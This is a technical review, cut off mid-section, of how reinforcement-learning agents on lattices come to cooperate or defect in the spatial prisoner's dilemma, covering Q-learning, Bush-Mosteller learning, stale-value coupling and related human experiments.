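# How reinforcement-learning agents come to cooperate in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

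## The game, the lattice and the learning rule

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model of cooperation in which agents sit at fixed places on a grid and repeatedly play the same two-choice game with their neighbours. Biologists and physicists have used it since the early 1990s to study when agents that seek only their own payoff will still cooperate. In most of that work, agents changed their behaviour by copying a neighbour. A newer group of models replaces copying with reinforcement learning, in which each agent tries actions, records the payoffs, and comes to prefer the actions with higher payoffs. This change of rule also changes which explanations of cooperation are possible.

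### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. A second condition, 2R > T + S, makes steady mutual cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other.

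Few lattice studies vary all four payoffs. Most leave one free parameter, usually called b. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, T = b (between 1 and 2) and P = S = 0. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) uses the weak form. In the strong prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, T = 1 + b, S = −b and P = 0, with b between 0 and 1. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the strong form. The two meanings of b are easy to confuse when comparing results. Both b = 1.1 in the weak game and b = 0.1 in the strong game give T = 1.1, but S is 0 in the weak game and −0.1 in the strong one.

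An agent with four neighbours plays four such games per round, making the same choice in all of them, and adds up the results:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak game, b = 1.4: cooperator earns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak game, b = 1.4: defector earns | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Strong game, b = 0.1: cooperator earns | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
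| Strong game, b = 0.1: defector earns | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

In the strong game, a cooperator gives up b per neighbour, here 0.4 in all, whatever the neighbours do. This can be read as a donation game in which each donation gives a neighbour 1 + b and lowers the giver's own payoff by b. In the weak game, a cooperator gives up b − 1 per *cooperating* neighbour and nothing per defecting neighbour, because both choices earn nothing against a defector. This tie hardly matters to an agent that copies others, but it matters a good deal to one that learns from its own payoffs, because the weak game gives such an agent no reason to stop cooperating when its neighbours all defect.

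The baseline for judging cooperation on a lattice is a population with no lattice, where everyone meets at random and the behaviour with the higher payoff spreads. The share of cooperators x then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(payoff to cooperators − payoff to defectors). Defectors get the higher payoff at every x, so cooperators disappear from any starting point short of full cooperation.

### The lattice and the clock

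The agents usually sit on an L × L square lattice whose edges wrap around, with one agent per site and four nearest neighbours each. Ku and colleagues use 2,500 agents, Mangold and colleagues use a 100 × 100 grid, and Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) use up to 2,000 sites a side in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. Szabó and colleagues needed the larger lattices near the point where cooperators die out, because a small population can lose its last few cooperators by chance.

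Under synchronous updating, all agents act, collect their payoffs, and then revise together. Under one-at-a-time (asynchronous) updating, the program repeatedly draws a single agent at random, which plays and revises before the next draw. L² draws make up one Monte Carlo step, so each agent gets one turn per step on average, but roughly 37% of agents get no turn in any given step. Some papers, including *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also use "Monte Carlo step" for a synchronous round in which every agent moves exactly once.

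Researchers usually report a run's cooperation level, which is the share of agents that cooperate, averaged over the final part of the run. They choose how long to wait before averaging and how many steps to include. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) averages over the final 5,000 of 100,000 steps. Ku and colleagues wait for two million rounds and average over the last 10,000.

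### Copying a neighbour

Martin Nowak and Robert May founded this line of work in 1992, when they put the weak game on a square lattice. Their agents had no memory and did not plan. In each round, an agent either cooperated with everybody or defected against everybody. It played its eight neighbours and itself, and then all agents simultaneously copied whoever had earned the most among those nine. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model, describes the best-known case, b = 1.85, in which clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up while the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318.

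Whether cooperators survive depends on the payoffs along their borders with defectors. In the simpler case of four neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns b, which is below 2. If the defectors along the border copy their highest-earning neighbours, they become cooperators and the block of cooperators gains a row. A ragged border favours defectors, because a defector touching two cooperators earns 2b, while a cooperator with only two cooperating neighbours earns 2. A lone defector inside the block earns the most, 4b, but this falls to 3b once a neighbour copies it. Cooperators therefore last where they form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. This effect is called network reciprocity, and a higher b weakens it by raising the payoffs of defectors that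 touch several cooperators.

The result at b = 1.85 is sensitive to the model's other assumptions. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed in 1993 that it disappeared when agents revised one at a time. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied a year later that the effect of space held in many other settings. *Robustness and fragility* (2024), the next chapter of the same textbook, gives some support to both sides by changing one assumption at a time. If agents choose at random in 5% of their revisions, cooperation falls to about 3%, nearly all of it from those random choices. Dropping self-play, revising in sequence, or raising P from 0 to 0.1 (which turns the weak game into a true prisoner's dilemma) also stops cooperation from emerging. Yet at b = 1.3, more than half the agents still cooperate with all four changes combined.

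Later work mostly swapped "copy the best" for a gentler imitation rule, the Fermi rule. An agent X picks one neighbour Y at random and adopts Y's behaviour with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[−(payoff of Y − payoff of X) / K]).

K measures how noisy the copying is. With b = 1.4 and K = 0.5, the border defector above, which earns 1.4, would copy the cooperator earning 3 with probability 0.96, while the cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.04. Agents copy only higher-earning neighbours as K approaches zero, and the probability of copying approaches 0.5 regardless of payoffs as K grows without limit.

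Under this rule, cooperators survive at low temptation and die out at high temptation, with sharp thresholds in between. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, had each agent play the weak game with four neighbours and itself. At K = 0.5, cooperators took over the whole lattice when the temptation b was below 1.2687, coexisted with defectors up to 1.6644, and died out above that. Self-play raises these thresholds because it gives every cooperator an extra point and every defector nothing. Without it, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found that the highest temptation cooperators can survive peaks at a noise of about K = 0.32 and falls to 1, meaning they tolerate no temptation, as K goes to zero or infinity. Moderate copying error therefore helps cooperators on this lattice.

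Cooperation is much harder to sustain in the strong game. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, ran it with four neighbours, one-at-a-time updating and K = 0.1, and cooperators went extinct once b (r in their notation) passed 0.02112. In a donation game, this means cooperators survive only if the recipient gains more than 48 times what the donor gives up. Many of the learning studies set b at 0.1, nearly five times the extinction threshold.

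The lattice also protects cooperators only under some kinds of copying. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated a range of two-player games under several imitation rules and rejected the accepted view that space robustly favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over that game's full payoff range, the gain in cooperation was substantial only when agents copied their best-earning neighbour outright. Network reciprocity is therefore better understood as an effect of the lattice combined with a particular copying rule than of the lattice alone.

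### Learning from one's own payoffs

The learning studies mostly use Q-learning, an algorithm from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation it can distinguish, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is its running estimate of the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the present round and later ones. An older alternative, Bush-Mosteller learning, keeps no table of values and makes an action more likely after it yields a high payoff.

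The agent chooses its action by the epsilon-greedy rule. It finds the row for its current state and takes the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random instead. With two actions, half of the random picks land on the higher-valued one, so the agent takes the lower-valued action with probability ε/2, as *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024) states for a related game. At an exploration rate of 0.01, this happens on average once in 200 choices.

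After the round the agent revises the one entry it used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest value in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry. At α = 0.1, an old estimate still has about 35% of the weight after ten updates. At α = 0.75, the value Mangold and colleagues use, it has about 6% after two. The discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and at γ = 0 it is worth only the immediate payoff of 1.

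This example uses the settings of Ku and colleagues (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, strong game with b = 0.1, payoffs averaged over the neighbours) and invented table values. An agent with four neighbours saw two of them cooperate last round. Its row for "two cooperators" gives 5.0 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting, so it defects. This time only one neighbour cooperates. The agent's average payoff is 1.1/4 = 0.275, and it moves to the row for "one cooperator", where the best entry is 4.1. The payoff plus the discounted best entry is 0.275 + 0.9 × 4.1 = 3.965, so the new value of defecting is 0.9 × 5.2 + 0.1 × 3.965 ≈ 5.077.

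Defecting still has a slightly higher value than cooperating. If the same thing happens the next time two neighbours have cooperated, and the other entries are unchanged, the value of defecting drops to 4.965 and the agent cooperates in that situation from then on, without having seen anyone else's earnings. The next state contributed 3.69 to the update and the payoff only 0.275, which is how a self-interested agent can learn to give up an immediate gain.

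An agent's learning depends heavily on which situations the rows of its table distinguish. With a self-regarding state, the agent bases its choice only on its own last action. The table then has four entries: the values of cooperating and defecting after having cooperated, and the same two after having defected. The neighbours affect the agent's payoffs, but it cannot base its choice on their actions, so it cannot learn a rule such as "cooperate if they did". An other-regarding state makes that possible. Ku and colleagues use the number of neighbours that just cooperated as the state, which gives five rows when there are four neighbours. Sheng and colleagues combine that count with the agent's own last action, for ten rows and twenty entries. With more rows, each comes up less often, so the agent learns its values more slowly.

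These agents all use independent Q-learning, in which each agent has its own table and treats the others as part of its environment. A single Q-learner in a fixed environment will converge to the true values if it visits every entry enough times and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Mangold and colleagues extend that guarantee to a lattice of learners, which seems to claim too much, because the proof requires an environment with fixed rules and here each agent's environment consists of other agents that are updating their own tables.

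### Copiers and learners at the same border

An agent that copies its neighbours must know what they earned, whereas a learning agent needs only its own payoffs and, at most, its neighbours' actions. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, count this in favour of learning as a model of people, who often see what others do but not what they gain by it. They also cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of people's strategic choices, so copying is partly realistic too.

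The more important difference for cooperation is that a copier compares its payoff with its neighbours' payoffs, while a learner compares the payoffs of its own two actions. In the earlier example of a straight border in the weak game with b = 1.4, a defector earns 1.4 and faces a cooperator earning 3. A copier in the defector's position switches to cooperation, which is how the cluster grew, even though the cooperator earns 3 because it has three cooperating neighbours and the copier will at first earn only 1. A learner in the same position tries both actions, earns 1 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, and keeps defecting, at least if only immediate payoffs count.

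The point holds more generally under myopic best response, a rule halfway between the two, in which an agent picks the action that would have given it the highest payoff against its neighbours' last moves. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested this rule on lattices, random networks and several others, and found that, from an even start, the network made almost no difference to the outcome in any of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma this is nearly true by definition, because defecting is a best reply to every neighbourhood. Q-learners differ from these agents in two ways that might matter. They give weight to later rounds, and they explore, so an action that has died out can come back, whereas a population of pure copiers that has lost its last cooperator never regains one. Mangold and colleagues do find a small number of cooperators left on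 a full lattice at every temptation they tried.

Researchers offer competing explanations for the higher levels of cooperation that other studies report. The oldest is that network reciprocity also works among learning agents, with cooperators still protected by forming clusters. Zheng and colleagues cite work that finds this effect only where agents play and learn within overlapping neighbourhoods. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial pattern among their cooperators and instead credit a learned form of reciprocity called conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates more readily when more of its neighbours have just done so. Another proposed explanation is payoff noise. The review describes a model in which noise with occasional very large jumps (Lévy noise) raised cooperation while ordinary bell-curve noise did not. Sheng and colleagues, who mixed Q-learners with agents that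 copy a random neighbour's last action, point to the diversity of learners. Social signals such as reputation are a further explanation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation shifts the weight an agent gives to its neighbours' payoffs relative to its own, and in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), it governs how much the agent explores.

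## Why learners left to themselves mostly defect

All of these explanations assume that learners on a bare lattice cooperate little. Fan, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* that Q-learning had failed to solve the problem of cooperation in most earlier studies, both in freely mixing populations and on homogeneous networks such as lattices. Mangold and colleagues describe the usual lattice result similarly, and argue that cooperators who know nothing of their surroundings cannot form clusters, so invading defectors replace them. That reasoning comes from the imitation models. In a population of learners, behaviour does not spread from site to site, so defectors cannot invade, and the payoffs explain the low cooperation more simply.

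### Defection as the better reply

If an agent's actions don't change its neighbours' behaviour, the payoffs set out earlier favour defection. With n cooperating neighbours, defecting yields (b − 1)n more than cooperating in the weak game, and b more per neighbour in the strong game, whatever n is. An agent that keeps trying both actions under these conditions will learn to defect.

Patience does not change this. If the neighbours do not react, later earnings are the same whichever action the agent takes now, so only the immediate payoffs differ. The same holds for an agent with a self-regarding state, because cooperating in one round does not change the payoffs available in the next. A high discount factor γ can therefore favour cooperation only where the agent's present choice affects what its neighbours do later. This fits Ku and colleagues' finding that cooperation became negligible once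 γ fell to 0.7.

It also doesn't help if the neighbours sometimes act at random. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse two stateless epsilon-greedy Q-learners playing a donation game. At every exploration rate, the long-run value of cooperating is lower than that of defecting by exactly the cost of the donation (b per neighbour in the strong game). Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner's preferred action is also its best reply, and Geng and colleagues prove that learning returns the values to such an outcome after a small disturbance.

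In one of Ku and colleagues' lattice runs, the assumption that neighbours do not react nearly holds. Each agent had a single neighbour, drawn at random from the four nearest. The choice did not have to be mutual, so most agents played against a neighbour that was observing a different agent. These agents defected persistently, and Ku and colleagues attribute the remaining cooperation to exploration alone. Cooperation was highest with three or four neighbours, but even then the average agent valued defecting above cooperating in every state. Sheng and colleagues found the same preference, in all ten of their states, among Q-learners with no copying agents next to them. Both results are averages, and some of Ku and colleagues' agents did prefer to cooperate. In Sheng and colleagues' model, a lattice of Q-learners alone still reached a cooperation level of about 0.29.

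### The exploration floor and the weak game's tie

Part of the remaining cooperation is an artefact of the epsilon-greedy rule. An agent that prefers defection still cooperates with probability ε/2, where ε is the exploration rate. This sets a minimum cooperation level of 0.5% at Ku and colleagues' rate of 0.01, 1% at the 0.02 that Mangold and colleagues use for their basic model, and 5% at a rate of 0.1. Exploration also makes agents that prefer cooperation sometimes defect. If a share p of choices would be cooperative without exploration, the observed level is p(1 − ε) + ε/2. An observed level of 10% at ε = 0.1 therefore corresponds to a p of only 5.6%.

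The same arithmetic raises a small doubt about Ku and colleagues' one-neighbour case. A confirmed defector exploring at a rate of 0.01 should cooperate once in 200 rounds and then return to defecting. That makes two switches, or a switching frequency of 0.01, but they report about 0.02. Either their agents always take the lower-valued action when they explore, rather than choosing at random, or a little of the cooperation has another cause.

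A second source is the tie in the weak game, where both actions yield nothing against a defector, so the advantage of defecting shrinks towards zero as cooperators disappear. Suppose all four neighbours prefer defection and explore at a rate of 0.02. An average of 0.04 neighbours then cooperate per round, so with b = 1.4 the expected payoff is 0.04 for cooperating and 0.056 for defecting. The difference is 0.016, compared with 0.4 in the strong game with b = 0.1. In about 96% of rounds no neighbour cooperates, and both actions yield nothing.

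A difference this small is hard to learn, particularly at the high learning rate Mangold and colleagues use. Which action an agent values more can then depend on what it was doing when a neighbour last cooperated. If it was cooperating, the value it gives to cooperating jumps. Once the neighbours go back to defecting, that value falls by 15% each time the agent cooperates (at the study's discount factor of 0.8), but it cannot fall below zero, because no payoff in the weak game is negative. If the agent gives defecting a value of zero, it may keep cooperating among defectors for a long time.

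This seems to explain why cooperation survives at high temptation in Mangold and colleagues' model better than their own account, in which players learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. No agent in the model can learn that, because its table records only the results of its own actions, and when its neighbours defect, it also earns nothing by cooperating. The strong game has no tie, so this source of cooperation disappears there.

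### Values that go stale

A third source also operates in the strong game, and it can be much larger. A Q-learner updates only the entry it has just used, so when it rarely explores, it rarely updates the value of its less-preferred action. That value then reflects how the partner was behaving some time ago.

Two learners with no state, Alice and Bob, are enough to show the effect. They play the strong game with b = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and for simplicity they ignore the future (γ = 0). After a period of mutual cooperation, both value cooperating at 1.00 and defecting at 0.90 (an invented figure). Then Bob defects once while exploring.

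| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's values afterwards (cooperate / defect) | Bob's values afterwards (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects (exploring) | 0.890 / 0.900 | 1.000 / 0.920 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 0.890 / 0.920 | 0.890 / 0.920 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 0.890 / 0.828 | 0.890 / 0.828 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 0.901 / 0.828 | 0.901 / 0.828 |

Bob's defection lowers Alice's payoff enough to make defecting look better to her, and her defection does the same to Bob. In round 3 both defect and earn nothing, so both lower their value for defecting. Neither updates its value for cooperating, which still mostly reflects earlier play when the other cooperated, so both cooperate again in round 4. Neither player has any record of what the other did, although the sequence looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. If each had also updated its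 value for cooperating in round 3, using the −0.1 that cooperating would have earned, that value would have dropped to 0.791, below the 0.828 for defecting, and both would have kept defecting.

Banchio and Mantegazza identified this mechanism while studying pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), and named it spontaneous coupling. Their two learners each hold two dollars and choose whether to put them into a pool, which multiplies the money by a factor g between 1 and 2 and splits it equally. Keeping the money always pays more. In simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At high g they cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles. Their initial value estimates were higher than anything the game could pay, so they overestimated both actions at first.

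The cycles last only if exploration is rare enough. Banchio and Mantegazza model learning as a smooth process in which many tiny updates average out, and find that a cooperative resting point exists if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 the limit is about two thirds, far above the rates researchers normally use. Their proof assumes that both learners start with the same values. When the starting values differ, the system is chaotic, though in their simulations the share of time spent cooperating stays fairly close to the formula. They also show that cooperation arises because each learner revises some values faster than others, not because of the epsilon-greedy rule itself. A learner that revises all its values at the same rate, or that can work out what payoff the other action would have given, learns the dominant action, which here is defection.

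Geng and colleagues give the current form of the result. Putting two dollars into the pool costs the player 2 − g and brings the other player g, so Banchio and Mantegazza's game is itself a donation game, and their limit is a case of the general one:

ε < 1 − √(cost / benefit).

Below this limit, there is a second resting point besides mutual defection. It lies where cooperating and defecting have equal value. If both learners prefer cooperation, occasional defections raise the value of defecting until it matches that of cooperating, and if both prefer defection, mutual defection lowers the value of defecting again. These opposing effects keep the pair at the boundary between the two preferences, switching back and forth. Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium because neither preference is stable by itself. The pair prefers cooperation more than half the time, and nearly all the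 time as ε approaches zero. Above the limit, the learners revise both values at similar rates, and mutual defection is the only resting point.

In the strong game the cost is b and the benefit 1 + b, so the limit is 1 − √(b/(1 + b)), or about 0.70 at b = 0.1. Putting the strong game's payoffs into Geng and colleagues' formula, and counting exploratory choices too, gives a cooperation level of ½ + ½√((1 + b)(1 − ε)² − b):

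| Exploration rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-equilibrium, b = 0.1 | 99% | 94% | 83% | 71% |
| Pseudo-equilibrium, b = 0.5 | 99% | 92% | 74% | none |
| Mutual defection, any b | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

At ε = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the same two learners can end up cooperating 94% or 5% of the time, depending only on their initial values. When exploration is very rare, the pair ends in defection if they start out preferring to defect and valuing cooperation less than the long-run value of mutual defection. From other starting points, they reach the pseudo-equilibrium. Geng and colleagues do not count this as a solution to the dilemma. They attribute it to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains the better action throughout.

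### How far the effect reaches

The formula describes two learners with no state, identical starting values, one experience per update and a learning rate so small that random variation averages out. Relaxing these conditions mostly weakens the effect. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, started pairs of memoryless learners with a slight preference for defection. In the game they played, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped from mutual defection within 10,000 rounds at any exploration rate between 0.025 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, 92% of pairs escaped, but both players cooperated in only about 16% of rounds.

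A player who tries cooperation alone makes mutual defection harder to escape, because this rewards the other player for defecting. Both players have to try cooperation at the same time, which happens in one round out of 400 at ε = 0.1, and they have to learn fast enough for a few such rounds to change their behavior. But fast learning also shortens the cooperation that follows. Compte found that escape was even harder when random shocks hit each player's payoffs separately.

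Over a long enough run, the cycles may die out. According to the main theorem of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), as the exploration rate of memoryless Q-learners goes to zero, so does the share of the long run they spend away from the game's strict equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. On this view, agents that cooperate in simulations have not finished learning. This seems to contradict Geng and colleagues, who find that cooperation becomes nearly complete in the same limit, but the two results probably differ in what they hold fixed. Geng and colleagues shrink the learning steps first, so chance never pushes the pair out of its cycle. With steps of a fixed size, chance eventually does, and Compte's runs suggest that the pair then has trouble returning to it.

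Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, also lets experimentation die away and derives a condition on the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether the players learn to cooperate or to defect. There is therefore no single theoretical answer yet to whether memoryless learners cooperate or defect in the long run.

None of these papers derives the pseudo-equilibrium for a lattice, and the pair formula would predict it poorly. Ku and colleagues draw their starting values at random between 0 and 1. At their settings the long-run value of mutual defection is only about 0.055, so most of their agents start optimistic by the two-player theory's standard, and a pair of such learners should cooperate about 99% of the time. Their lattice agents cooperate far less. Coupling requires two learners whose payoffs depend mainly on each other. An agent with four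 neighbours supplies only a quarter of each neighbour's payoff, and each neighbour also reacts to three others, so the synchronised return to cooperation in the table above is much less likely. Ku and colleagues' agents also keep a separate row for each number of cooperating neighbours, which the pair theory leaves out. Coupling between neighbours could still contribute to their cooperation level, but how much is unknown.

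### What a claimed mechanism has to beat

The three sources differ greatly in how much cooperation they can produce. Exploration contributes a known amount, usually between 0.5% and 5%, which researchers can subtract. No formula gives the contribution of the tie in the weak game, so a researcher who wants to exclude it has to repeat the run with strong-game payoffs. Stale values can produce anything from no cooperation to nearly full cooperation in a pair, and no theory yet predicts how much they produce on a lattice.

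Sheng and colleagues get a cooperation level of about 0.3 from Q-learners alone, so that level is not in itself evidence for clusters, reciprocity or any other added ingredient. An ingredient should be tested against a control run that lacks it but has the same payoffs, exploration rate, learning rate and starting values. Even a clear gain over that control can mislead if the ingredient also changes how often agents update their estimate of the action they use less. For example, a rule that makes successful agents explore less keeps their old estimates in place for longer, and could raise cooperation for that reason alone.

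One way to check whether stale values are sustaining cooperation is to start every agent with a preference for defection, because coupling rarely begins from there at moderate learning rates. Another is to run the simulation several times longer, in case the cycles are only slow to fail. The most direct check, which follows from Banchio and Mantegazza's result, is to have each agent update the values of both actions every round, using the payoff the other action would have earned against the same neighbours. If cooperation falls to the level that exploration alone produces, stale values were sustaining it. This test works cleanly only if agents cannot see what their neighbours did. If they can, updating the untried action also requires guessing how the neighbours would have responded to it, and a program that assumes they would have acted as before removes reciprocity as well as staleness.

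## Whether clusters protect cooperators who learn

A Q-learner compares only its own two actions, and defecting earns more both inside and outside a cluster, so a cluster gives it no direct reason to cooperate. Clusters could still protect a learner that judges its payoffs by whether they reach a fixed standard. Such an agent may keep cooperating in a cluster because it earns enough there, even though it would earn more by defecting. The best evidence that clusters help learners comes from agents of this type.

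### Learning from satisfaction

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed their learning rule in the 1950s. A Bush-Mosteller learner has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, which is the payoff it regards as satisfactory. After each round it turns its payoff r into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

s = tanh[β(r − A)],

where β sets how strongly the agent reacts. A positive stimulus makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, and a negative one makes it less likely:

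- after cooperating, p ← p + (1 − p)s if s is positive, and p ← p + ps if s is negative;
- after defecting, p ← p − ps if s is positive, and p ← p − (1 − p)s if s is negative.

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, used this rule to test whether fixed neighbours help learners cooperate. They put 100 agents on a ring, each linked to the k nearest agents, half on each side. The agents played a donation game in which cooperating cost 1 per neighbour and gave each neighbour either 2 or 6, and each agent averaged its payoff over its neighbours. In one treatment the agents kept their places, and in the other the program moved every agent to a random place after each round. The learning rule, the payoffs and the number of neighbours were the same in both treatments.

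When each agent had two neighbours and the benefit was 6, agents in fixed places cooperated more than agents whose places were shuffled. Fixed places made little difference when the benefit was 2. At a benefit of 6, the effect held over a fairly wide range of aspiration levels and error rates but shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

Ezaki and Masuda also measured assortment, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates minus the probability that a defector's neighbour does. It was about zero when agents were shuffled, and tended to be positive in the runs where keeping agents in fixed places raised cooperation.

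The payoffs suggest why the size of the benefit matters. The table uses Ezaki and Masuda's main settings (two neighbours, A = 1, β = 0.2) and gives each payoff followed by the stimulus it produces:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 6: cooperator | −1 / −0.38 | 2 / +0.20 | 5 / +0.66 |
| Benefit 6: defector | 0 / −0.20 | 3 / +0.38 | 6 / +0.76 |
| Benefit 2: cooperator | −1 / −0.38 | 0 / −0.20 | 1 / 0 |
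| Benefit 2: defector | 0 / −0.20 | 1 / 0 | 2 / +0.20 |

When the benefit is 6, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to be satisfied. Its probability of cooperating, p, then rises, for example from 0.80 to 0.84. Two adjacent cooperators can therefore sustain each other even with defectors on both sides. A defector among defectors earns nothing and becomes more likely to try cooperating, so new pairs keep forming. Defectors next to a cooperator are satisfied too, which limits how far cooperation can spread. When the benefit is 2, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour is dissatisfied, and one with two only just reaches its aspiration level, so neither becomes more likely to cooperate.

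Similar arithmetic explains the effect of extra neighbours. Each cooperating neighbour adds the benefit divided by k to an agent's average payoff, so one cooperator covers the agent's cost of cooperating only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than k.

Position caused this effect, because nothing else differed between the treatments. But Ezaki and Masuda's main comparisons average only the first 25 rounds, and every agent starts with an 80% probability of cooperating. The Q-learning studies discard thousands of rounds before measuring. An arrangement that slows the early decline of cooperation may not preserve it for that long.

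### Experiments with people

Ezaki and Masuda chose this design to match a laboratory experiment. David Rand and colleagues had found in 2014 that fixed networks helped people cooperate when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Earlier experiments with lower ratios had found no link between network structure and how much people cooperated. The simulated learners reproduce both results.

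*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), one of the earlier experiments, compared groups of people on a wrapped 4 × 4 lattice with people in a non-spatial treatment. Each player on the lattice made a single choice that applied to all four neighbours. Participants revised their choices in a consistent way, but not one that promotes cooperation on networks. However, a lattice this small is a weak test of clustering. Eleven of the 16 sites, including the player's own, lie within two steps of any player, which leaves little room for a cluster with an interior.

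Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, avoided the problem of size by working out how the behaviour people had shown in experiments would play out in much larger populations. They modelled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and people whose choices depended on their neighbours' moves and their own last move. Cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a population with no network.

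People may fail to benefit from networks because they pay little attention to what others earn. Cimini and Sanchez (2015), in *How Evolutionary Dynamics Affects Network Reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared most of the proposed rules for how players revise their behaviour. Networks made no difference under any of those that ignored neighbours' payoffs. Ezaki and Masuda extended those simulations and found an exception when they raised the benefit and kept the number of neighbours low.

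In another lattice study, *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2021), some agents took their stimulus from the whole neighbourhood and others only from their own performance. The agents that responded to the neighbourhood sustained cooperation and formed clusters with strong borders, while those that responded only to their own performance failed to sustain it. These findings suggest that agents usually need some information about their neighbours' success to sustain clusters, and independent learners do not have that information.

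The match between Bush-Mosteller learners and people is also limited evidence that people learn by reinforcement. Zheng and colleagues point out that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same experimental patterns, and that behavioural experiments have not yet directly tested the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning.

### Where agents play and where they learn

On a lattice where agents copy one another, each agent plays the agents in its interaction neighbourhood and may copy those in its learning neighbourhood. Most models use the same four neighbours for both. In *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism*, Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found that network reciprocity works among learners only where the two neighbourhoods overlap, a finding that Zheng and colleagues cite.

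Overlap between the neighbours an agent plays and those it copies also matters, though complete overlap is not always best. In *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, Wu and Wang (2007) had agents on a 200 × 200 lattice play the strong game with their four nearest neighbours and copy by the Fermi rule, with K = 0.1. Cooperation increased markedly when agents could also copy their next-nearest neighbours, and at low temptation cooperators eliminated defectors. When agents could copy anyone in the population and revised their strategies one at a time, cooperators died out at any positive temptation.

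Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues had concluded instead that cooperators do best when the two neighbourhoods coincide. They assumed that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, while in Wu and Wang's model the influence is strong. Wu and Wang attribute the disagreement to such differences in the updating rules. Both studies agree that copying has to stay fairly local, because a cluster cannot protect its members if they copy successful defectors from far away.

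An independent Q-learner with a self-regarding state has no learning neighbourhood. The finding of Wang, Shi and Zhou therefore probably depends on agents taking some information from others. If so, it supports the claim that clusters protect cooperators who also learn socially, rather than cooperators who learn in any way.

### Emptying the lattice

Mangold and colleagues examined the role of space by leaving a share of their lattice sites empty. In the simplest version, agents could not move and could only cooperate or defect. Cooperation rose steadily as the share of empty sites increased. With only 10% of sites occupied, cooperation hardly depended on the temptation b.

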